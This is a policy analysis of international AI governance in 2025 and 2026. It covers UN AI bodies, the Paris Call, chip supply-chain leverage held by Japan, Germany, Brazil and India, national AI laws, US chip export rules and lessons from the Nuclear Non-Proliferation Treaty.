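The General Assembly created the two UN bodies on 26 August 2025 without a vote, so India, Germany, Brazil and Japan all accepted them, as did the great powers. That agreement ended in February 2026, when the Assembly had to approve the 40 members of the scientific panel and the United States forced a vote. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

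None of the four countries voted against the panel or abstained. Germany and Japan thus differed slightly but clearly from the United States, which argued that the UN was overstepping its role. The panel's members include researchers from countries that do not build frontier models, such as Balaraman Ravindran of India and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil.

The General Assembly set the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel gives each Dialogue a summary of the evidence. No government has to endorse that document or the chairs' summary, which makes it easier for states with opposing views to take part.

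In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives all of them the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He presented both bodies mainly as ways to help governments reach agreements they still had to make: common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and safeguards to match. More than a year after creating the two bodies, the UN had a place to discuss such rules but had not started to negotiate them.

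### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to discuss frontier AI. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

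Under the Call, governments, researchers and developers would create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to keep the ability to shut down their models, even during training or internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for employees to report dangers.

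These commitments are more detailed than anything in the New Delhi Declaration, but they leave the companies much discretion. For example, developers support outside testing only "where appropriate". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the text sets no common limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks it lacks force. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

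Germany, India and Brazil did not sign either, and the French government does not list their leaders among those who attended. Sources conflict on whether Japan signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a Dutch government page from the following day, lists nine signatory states, including Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. But a day later, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Takaichi had not signed.

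The Dutch list may be a list of participants. Its nine states are France and the eight countries whose leaders took part, according to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026). It also leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI, which the Canadian list includes. The Call remained open to new supporters, so Japan could have joined overnight, but it more likely took part without signing.

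Prime Minister Takaichi told the meeting that advanced AI could be used in cyberattacks and could escape control, and that countries had to respond together (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026). She also repeated that Japan wants to host a summit soon. If Japan did stay out, it was not because it doubted the risks. It may have preferred not to sign a text that the United States had not signed, or to stay free to draft its own, but both explanations are guesses.

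Black Forest Labs of Germany and Sakana AI of Japan signed the Call, apparently going further than their governments. Neither company builds frontier models, so the promises restrict them less than they restrict OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Guterres's appeal for a global framework

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. When it closed on 23 November, Guterres asked UN members to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. He also wanted countries to share more information about serious incidents and near misses. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI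 risk management framework within a year* (2026).

A framework need not be a treaty, and Guterres did not say it should be. He did call for a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, telling the Security Council the next day that governments should urgently begin negotiating one.

The secretary-general can propose a deadline but cannot make states negotiate. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to decide how hard to push for a result. India, Germany, Brazil and Japan could help by asking the General Assembly for a mandate, since they have already accepted the two bodies Guterres wants to build on. The United States would almost certainly object, but it has no veto in the Assembly.

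### Did wider support cost safety commitments?

Critics of the recent summits say that hosts gained more signatures by dropping commitments on severe risks. The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Supporters | United States | China | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | G7 and EU; 66 countries and regions in the Friends Group by March 2026 | Yes | No | Weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves |
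| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier models |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 countries | No | Yes | Brief reference to earlier work on safety |
| BRICS statement, July 2025 | BRICS members | No | Yes | No specific measures |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | General support for secure AI |
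| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies on the first list | No | No | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |

The summit statements are consistent with this criticism. From Bletchley to New Delhi, the number of supporters tripled while the wording on severe risks almost disappeared. The change in company pledges between Seoul and New Delhi is also consistent with it.

Developing countries may not have demanded the change. India, Brazil and China all endorsed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm. The only reported demand to leave existential risk out of a summit text came from the United States, before the Paris summit in 2025. A year later India published a text that avoided the subject, and the United States signed it, as France had failed to get it to do in Paris. The missing commitments therefore seem more likely to have been left out to win American support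 than to win support from the Global South, although nobody has published the drafts that could settle this.

The Hiroshima process also shows that many governments will support a text on severe risks if it requires little of them. Its code places the work on developers, and most members of the Friends Group have no frontier developer, so they can support the code while doing almost nothing themselves. This is one reason to be careful with the figure of 66.

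Hosts such as India and Brazil can reasonably reply that most countries use models that foreign companies build and have no frontier laboratory to inspect or regulate, so a meeting only about severe risks gives them little to decide. Computer Weekly noted in its report on the Paris summit that the Bletchley and Seoul meetings had focused on risk but had faced criticism for not being inclusive. Governments that come to discuss skills, public services and access to computing power are at least present when someone raises safety.

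That is a reason for a summit to discuss development and access, but not for its final text to leave out severe risks, since a host can include both. Barbados did this at Bridgetown, where participants called for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control and for regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

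The New Delhi Declaration can also be criticized on access, because it does not oblige any government or company to provide chips, money or models. Countries that came for these things left with voluntary initiatives. Hosts could offer a better bargain, with real access in return for support on testing and incident reports, but American and Chinese companies own most of the computing power and most of the strongest models, and no host can promise these on their behalf.

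## Supplies, markets and dependence on foreign technology

The leading American and Chinese AI companies depend on other countries for parts and customers. Factories make the most advanced AI chips with Japanese materials, on machines that contain German parts, and AI companies want to sell in India, Germany, Brazil and Japan. These four countries in turn need foreign chips, models and cloud services, and Germany and Japan also rely on American military protection.

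Supplying something important gives a government leverage only if it can cut off the supply and the buyer cannot quickly avoid the harm. A large market share does not guarantee this, because the buyer may have stocks or a second supplier, and the government may lack the legal power to stop the sale. Stopping it may also hurt the seller more than the buyer.

Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers lost much of their South Korean business because Japan restricted exports during a dispute with South Korea. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for sales to South Korea of three chip-making materials, including hydrogen fluoride and some photoresists. Japan continued to grant licences, and South Korean chip factories kept running. Within two years South Korea had cut its imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride by more than four-fifths, largely by turning to its own producers. Advanced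 photoresists were harder to replace, so Samsung bought some from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

### How an advanced chip depends on Japan and Germany

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco, make about half of the world's wafers. In a chip factory, a coater/developer spreads a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist over the wafer. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the photoresist. The coater/developer then washes away part of the photoresist, and other machines etch the exposed pattern into the layer underneath. The factory repeats these steps for dozens of layers, and the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

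Japan is strongest in the steps just before and after the lithography machine. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu have about 90 per cent of the market for EUV photoresists, according to Digital Today. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports* (2025) puts Japan's share of that market at 95 per cent and its share of the market for all photoresists at more than 70 per cent. Tokyo Electron had 91 per cent of the market for coater/developers in 2025, according to the investor site Envalith.

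Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and it relies on two German companies, Trumpf and Zeiss, as the sole suppliers of the lasers and mirrors. Trumpf's laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Zeiss's mirrors then direct the light onto the wafer. The machines use mirrors because glass lenses would absorb EUV light.

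Withholding photoresists would have the quickest effect. They degrade within months, so a factory cannot store several years' supply, and it must requalify its process before switching to another product. In an older report, *Japanese companies are likely to continue dominating the photoresist market*, UBS forecast that Japan would keep its technological lead until at least 2030. But Japanese producers were latecomers to this market, as Murashige (2023) notes in *Trends in High-End Photoresists*, so others could catch up too. The American toolmaker Lam Research already sells a dry photoresist that needs no liquid coating.

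German optics would be harder to replace, but withholding them would take longer to have an effect, because existing lithography machines would keep working as long as ASML could service them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Precision optics was one of the main obstacles.

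The Japanese government controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The German government has less control over the parts that Zeiss and Trumpf supply to ASML than their importance suggests, because the companies deliver them within the EU's single market, where most goods with both civilian and military uses need no export licence. The Dutch government then licenses exports of the finished machines, and it has never allowed an EUV machine to go to China.

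The United States also claims authority, under its foreign direct product rules, over some chip-making equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out. ASML makes an important part of its light source at its factory in San Diego. Germany could therefore help the United States withhold EUV machines from China, but it could hardly organise an embargo against the United States.

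### Japan's 2023 export controls

Japan has already used its position against China, though in cooperation with the United States. The United States restricted its exports of chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and pressed Japan and the Netherlands to follow. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of advanced equipment, including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing materials, lithography and etching. Companies can ship to 42 countries, including the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, under a simplified licence. Sales to China need closer approval, although the rules do not name China.

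The controls made advanced chips harder and more expensive to produce in China but did not stop production. Japanese toolmakers did well at first because Chinese factories bought as many unrestricted machines as they could. China accounted for more than 40 per cent of Tokyo Electron's sales for much of 2024.

Japanese toolmakers later lost sales in China. TrendForce (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that Tokyo Electron, Screen Holdings and Kokusai Electric together sold nearly 20 per cent less equipment for forming circuits on wafers to China than a year earlier. Chinese toolmakers gained market share from Japanese, European and American rivals. The controls are probably not the only reason, since China was subsidising its own toolmakers long before 2023. But they gave Chinese factories another reason to buy local machines, so using the controls shortens the time that Japan will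 have this leverage.

China can also retaliate. It produces most of the world's gallium and germanium, which go into specialised chips and optics, and it dominates rare earth processing. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan might respond militarily if China attacked Taiwan. According to TrendForce, rumours followed that Japan had quietly tightened photoresist exports, which raised fears about Chinese chip production. In January 2026 China banned exports of goods with military uses to Japanese military users.

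### Brazil's minerals and energy

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* names Brazil among nine countries where the mining and refining of raw materials for chips are concentrated. Brazil supplies about 90 per cent of the world's niobium, but most of it goes into strong steel and very little into chips. Brazil's rare earths matter more for military AI, because drones and missiles need rare-earth magnets. Its known rare-earth reserves are second only to China's.

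These reserves give Brazil little leverage yet because it mines only a small fraction of world output and has little capacity to separate the metals. To gain leverage, Brazil would first need mines and processing plants that foreign manufacturers rely on, and these usually take many years to build. Its most likely customers would be countries trying to buy less from China, so Brazil would gain influence in Washington rather than Beijing. The US government's development bank is already helping to finance Serra Verde, Brazil's main rare-earth mine.

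Brazil also gets nearly 90% of its electricity from renewable sources, which attracts companies that need power for data centres. A government can tax or inspect a data centre on its territory, or limit its electricity. But Brazil competes with many other countries for data centres, and an owner who expects political interference can build elsewhere.

### India's engineers, users and data centres

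About a fifth of the world's chip designers work in India, according to the Indian government. Many of them work for American companies. India cannot withhold their labour without closing offices that provide some of the country's best-paid jobs, and the engineers could emigrate.

India's users are a better source of leverage. Sam Altman said in February 2026 that 100 million Indians used ChatGPT every week. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the New Delhi summit that month brought investment commitments of $200 billion. Foreign companies cannot quickly move the data centres they build in India, so Indian regulators will gain power over them as the money arrives.

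India has already shown that it is willing to close its market. In June 2020, two weeks after the deadly border clash with Chinese troops, it banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. TikTok lost its largest foreign market almost overnight, but this did not make the Chinese government give way in the border stand-off, which lasted until 2024. The ban did India little harm because users could switch to Instagram and YouTube. Blocking the leading American AI models would do more harm, since Indian software companies build products on them. The American developers might directly lose less than one would expect from their number of Indian users, because many Indians use the free versions.

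### Pax Silica

Since December 2025 the United States has been organising suppliers in Pax Silica, a grouping that covers critical minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure. Japan was one of seven countries that signed its founding declaration, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The declaration is not binding (Ng, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, 2025).

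India joined Pax Silica, a US-led semiconductor alliance, on 20 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. Roy links the decision to better relations with the United States after disputes over trade and oil (*India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*, 2026). Germany was a member by June, according to The National (*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). The EU joined later that month, after initial opposition from France (Brookings). Brazil did not join.

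ITIF counted 25 signatories by August 2026. Those that Start Magazine lists, besides the United States, are:

- in Asia and the Pacific, Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- in Europe, Britain, Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the EU
- in the Middle East, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates
- in Latin America, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama

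Taiwan supports the principles through a separate statement.

On 15 November 2026, ten countries, including the United States, India and Japan, signed the San Francisco Declaration and planned working groups on subjects such as supply chains and technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the same week, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Some EU members worried that the American rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate.

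The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers see Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The members cannot yet do so, because the San Francisco Declaration contains neither a common list of controlled technologies nor binding limits on exports to China. Funding is also uncertain. The State Department announced a $250 million fund in March, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent.

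The United States also weakens its case for export controls. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the US government asks partners to coordinate controls while letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. It is asking Japanese and German companies to give up Chinese customers that an American company may still serve.

Membership of Pax Silica could make it harder for middle powers to organise separately. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that signed a related American statement on AI in June. In it, the department would tell them they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter's immediate target appears to be China's new AI cooperation organisation, but the wording could also cover a group led by India, Germany or Japan. It is unclear whether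 the department sent the letter.

### How domestic law can bind foreign developers

German or Brazilian regulators need American permission to inspect an office in San Francisco, but they can set conditions for selling a product in their own countries, fine a company that breaks those conditions and block its service. These measures work if access to the market is worth more to the company than the cost of complying.

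The EU's AI Act applies directly in Germany, including to foreign developers. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to:

- document how they built and tested the model
- explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it
- publish a summary of the training data
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

Developers of free open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

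The Act presumes such a risk if developers used more than 10²⁵ operations to train the model. They must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and try to make it misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw a model from the EU market. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

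In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. They were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies that use AI more time, but it does not suspend the duties of frontier developers.

The EU AI Act exempts military and national security uses, so a company that sells the same model to the public and to an army must follow it only for the public version. The rules also apply mainly when a company puts a model on the EU market. A developer that keeps its strongest model for internal research can largely avoid them, even though the model may be dangerous before anyone sells it.

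The Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so Germany can influence them only through its vote and its political influence in Brussels. The Act has still changed how companies behave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but Meta still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

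Brazil is considering a law of similar scope. The Senate passed AI bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025. The bill still needs the chamber's approval and the president's signature to become law. It would sort AI systems by risk and allow fines of up to 50 million reais or 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil. It would also ban autonomous weapons, but it exempts AI that serves only national defence, so the ban would have little effect on the Brazilian armed forces.

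Brazilian regulators can already act under other laws. In July 2024 the data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training its AI on Brazilians' personal data and threatened daily fines. Meta suspended some AI features in Brazil. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object. Brazil obtained a privacy concession from a company with many Brazilian users, but delaying a frontier model would have been a much larger demand.

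Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, is mainly meant to encourage AI research and use. Businesses have a general duty to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, give advice and publish information, but the Act contains no fines. A foreign company that ignored this advice would risk its reputation and its relations with the Japanese government.

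India has decided against a general AI law for now. The guidelines its electronics ministry published in November 2025 recommend voluntary safeguards and rely on existing laws on data, consumers and online content. India has binding rules in narrower areas. Since February 2026, for example, online platforms have had to label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. Such rules affect how companies offer AI to the public but do not require them to test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

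A frontier developer that sells in all four countries must obey ordinary national law in each, but only the EU imposes enforceable duties designed for the developer's most capable models.

### Dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and models

In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings. A similar order could quickly cut off a company in Munich or Bengaluru, even if its own government had good relations with Washington.

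Running models domestically removes only part of this risk. Gupta writes that 90 per cent of India's AI computing runs on American servers, and that the Indian government's programme has installed more than 38,000 processors, all foreign. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, is training models for robots and factories, but Brookings notes that it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. The United States could not switch these processors off as easily as a cloud service, but it could restrict replacements and further purchases. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have rationed chips by country, but withdrew the rule before it took effect.

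A cloud company has also cut off an Indian customer. In July 2025 Microsoft, an American company, suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara that India had not agreed to. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week.

Armed forces take a greater risk, because an army that uses a foreign model depends on design choices it may not be able to inspect. Gupta compares this to India's Rafale fighter jets, whose French makers kept the source code, so India needs French approval for major changes, including adding its own weapons. A supplier could also slow a model down or withdraw its best version without openly ending the contract, though Gupta does not show that any AI company has done this to a foreign army.

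Isolated systems reduce the danger of a remote shutdown. In 2025 the German armed forces' IT company, BWI, chose Google technology for a private cloud that runs without a connection to Google or the internet. The armed forces can keep using it during a political dispute, but the system would eventually need updates and spare parts. Gupta wants contracts to prohibit suppliers from withdrawing services during a conflict, though a company could hardly honour that clause if its own government ordered it to withdraw them.

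### Security guarantees and tariffs

Germany and Japan depend on the United States for defence as well as technology, relying on American nuclear protection and the tens of thousands of American troops based in each country. The United States could influence a dispute over AI by delaying a weapons delivery or holding back intelligence, without threatening to leave an alliance. Japan would have to weigh any restriction on photoresist exports to American chipmakers against the American help it would need in a war over Taiwan.

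India and Brazil are more exposed to tariffs. In August 2025 President Trump threatened countries with higher tariffs and limits on chip exports if their digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. That month the United States raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, partly because India bought Russian oil. In February 2026, shortly before India joined Pax Silica, the United States agreed to lower them to 18 per cent. The timing suggests that trade relations influenced India's decision to join, but India also wanted investment and chip technology.

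Brazil resisted similar pressure. The United States raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50 per cent in 2025, citing the prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro and court orders against American social media companies. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro anyway. In November the United States removed the extra tariffs on coffee, beef and other foods, which had become expensive for American shoppers. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law used to impose these tariffs did not authorise them, but a president can still impose some tariffs under other trade laws.

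The United States also seeks promises about regulation. The countries that signed its AI statement in June 2026 committed to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The statement does not change any signatory's laws, but American negotiators can quote it when they object to new ones.

### China's draft export controls

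Many companies in India and Brazil use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and can run on local machines. They are also the most obvious fallback if the United States restricts access to its own models. That fallback became less certain on 16 October 2026, when China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt, and later open-source releases would go through a simpler licensing process. Until China adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according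 to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

China cannot take back a model that a Brazilian university has already downloaded, but it could refuse to release the next one, and the downloaded model would fall further behind every month. The exemption for online access also leaves users dependent on servers that a Chinese company controls. Buying from both the United States and China protects a country if one of them cuts off supply, but the country still needs permission from the US or Chinese government to get the strongest models.

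### Which assets could work as leverage

The table applies the same test to each asset. Its estimates of replacement time are rough because the other side would spend far more on substitutes in a crisis than it does now.

| Asset | Who can restrict it | How soon the other side could replace it | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese photoresists and coating machines | Japan | Probably several years for the most advanced products | Lost sales and retaliation by China or the United States |
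| German optics and lasers | Mainly the Netherlands, through licences for finished machines; partly the United States | China perhaps around 2030 | Conflict with EU partners and the United States |
| Access to the EU market | The European Commission, under laws that Germany helps to write | Companies could not replace it with one market of similar wealth outside the United States and China | Delayed access to new models; American tariffs |
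| Brazilian minerals | Brazil | Immediately for most rare earths, since Brazil supplies few; longer for niobium | Lost investment |
| Indian users and data centres | India | Users are hard to replace, though they bring in limited revenue | Harm to Indian companies that use foreign models |

Of the four countries, only Japan has a government that could, by itself, seriously disrupt a great power's AI industry by withholding supplies. Japan can count on American support when it restricts supplies to China, and it has already accepted some of the losses this causes. Restricting supplies to the United States would threaten both Japan's protector and Japan's own economy, because the shortage would first hit chip factories in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Japan itself. Existing data centres would keep working, and better algorithms could get more out of the remaining chips.

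Japan, Germany and the Netherlands could cause more damage together, by withholding both materials and machines. Brookings expects that even a cautious effort by middle powers to build their own AI capacity could lead the United States to restrict chips, tighten cloud contracts, impose tariffs or use its security relationships as leverage. An embargo would provoke much stronger retaliation, and any German or Japanese government seems very unlikely to risk that for a treaty on AI. Some treaty proposals include trade penalties against states that stay out, but governments imposing them would have to be just as willing to accept the consequences.

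The supplies are more useful for deterring a cutoff than for winning concessions. If the United States cut off Japanese users from its AI models, Japan could slow exports that American chipmakers need, and officials in Washington know this. Brookings sees this mutual dependence as a reason for all sides to show restraint and advises against using it to apply pressure. That seems right for Japan and Germany, which have more to lose from a breakdown in relations than they could gain from one negotiation.

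Market rules would be easier to use jointly. India, Brazil and Japan could require the same safety tests and incident reports that the EU already requires. Developers would have little extra work, since they have to prepare most of this for Europe, and they could no longer avoid the duties by leaving one market. The main risk would be American retaliation, which would be harder to direct at four large economies than at one. But India and Japan have chosen light regulation because they want investment, and Germany has argued for lighter EU rules, so the four would first have to agree that they want stricter rules. Even then, they could require tests of the models that companies sell to their citizens, but not of those that the American or Chinese armed forces use.

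## The demand for equal obligations and access to technology

A treaty that holds every country at its present level of AI capability protects the countries that are ahead. The United States and China would keep the strongest models and most of the chips, while India and Brazil would promise not to build what they do not yet have. Governments in that position usually demand either the same duties for everyone or compensation for unequal ones.

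In the talks on autonomous weapons, this dispute is partly about definitions. In *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms in the Age of LAWS*, a paper for the Indian think tank Takshashila, Madhavan (2025) observes that technologically advanced states tend to prefer narrow definitions, which leave them more freedom, while many states without the technology want stricter ones. Madhavan adds that voluntary rules may discourage weaker states from developing these weapons while stronger states interpret the rules as they like.

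The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its sponsors wanted India, Brazil, West Germany and Japan to give up the option of building nuclear weapons, and each responded differently.

### The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify, the last being China, which first tested a device in October 1964. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built nuclear weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five can veto.

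Non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material from civilian use. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states may not help others acquire nuclear weapons, but they keep their own and have no duty to admit inspectors. As Madhavan notes, nuclear-armed states wanted the treaty largely to stop others from building arsenals, although its supporters justified it as a first step towards complete disarmament.

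In return, non-nuclear states obtained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise of negotiations on disarmament and a review conference every five years. The disarmament promise has no deadline. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so dissatisfied members could threaten to oppose its extension. They gave up that leverage in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

### What India, Brazil, Germany and Japan paid

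India and Brazil helped draft a 1965 General Assembly resolution that called for a balance of duties between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Neither thought the finished Non-Proliferation Treaty provided one, and both abstained when the Assembly commended it in 1968.

India had lost a war to China in 1962, and it refused to join the treaty, which would have let China keep the bomb while denying it to India. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporters, including West Germany and Japan, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur power station, but stopped after Congress tightened export law in 1978. India tested again in May 1998 and faced new sanctions, including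 from the United States and Japan.

Ten years later the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that customers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. In return, India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards and repeated its promise not to test. The group decides by consensus, so Germany, Japan and Brazil all had to agree. India's refusal had restricted its trade for 34 years, but it eventually got the trade without giving up the bomb. Few states could repeat this. The United States wanted India as a partner against China and as a customer. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it.

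Brazil's ambassador in Washington, João Augusto de Araújo Castro, argued in 1971 that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was part of an attempt to freeze the distribution of world power. Brazil also wanted access to the whole nuclear fuel cycle. In 1975 it ordered up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with technology to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. Only one of those reactors has started operating. The Brazilian navy meanwhile developed its own enrichment centrifuges in secret.

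Brazil joined the NPT in 1998 on the same terms it had rejected thirty years earlier. By then its 1988 constitution allowed only peaceful nuclear activities, and it had set up a joint inspection agency with Argentina, so it gave up little by joining. The delay had given its navy time to master uranium enrichment, a capability Brazil kept. Brazil still has not accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections, and cites the slow pace of nuclear disarmament.

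West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976. Both feared that inspectors would learn industrial secrets and slow their reactor industries, while American and Soviet competitors escaped inspection. The United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to inspectors. The IAEA then wrote a standard agreement that concentrated inspections on selected points where nuclear material moves through a plant. West Germany also secured a role for Euratom, the European nuclear agency, whose inspectors already worked in West German plants. Japan insisted on terms no worse than Euratom's and obtained a renewed American promise of protection in 1975.

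West Germany and Japan therefore got more by signing and delaying ratification than Brazil got by staying out. Their sponsors badly wanted them to join because both could have built a bomb, and the nuclear powers gave up little by making the concessions. American protection also made it easier for the two countries to go without nuclear weapons. India had no such guarantee, and better inspection terms could not have replaced one.

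### American chip rules

The United States has already tried to sort countries by how much AI computing power they may buy. The Biden administration issued a rule to do this in January 2025, in its last days in office. Digital Watch's *US scraps Biden AI chip export rule* describes three tiers of countries. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* lists Germany, Japan and 16 other partners in the favoured group, to which companies could generally have shipped advanced AI chips without a licence. The United States would probably have refused licences for China and other countries under its arms embargoes. India and Brazil were in the middle tier with most of the world.

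The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, explained the middle tier in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Officials would normally have approved licences until a country reached its allocation, and refused them after that. The allocation was equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 2025 to 2027. Small orders would not have counted towards it, nor would data centres built by cloud companies that met security conditions. But the operators with the widest permission would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, with no more than 7 per cent in any one other country.

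Renting chips from an American ally would not have got around these limits. The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, required a company that received chips under the allies' exemption to certify how it would use them. A German or Japanese company would have needed American permission to rent the chips to an Indian or Brazilian one for training a closed model with 10²⁶ operations or more, and so would have had to help enforce the limit on India and Brazil.

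The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department argued that it would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, according to AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Officials planned to negotiate with individual countries instead. The withdrawal freed India and Brazil from a fixed limit but left them without a published rule on how many chips they could buy.

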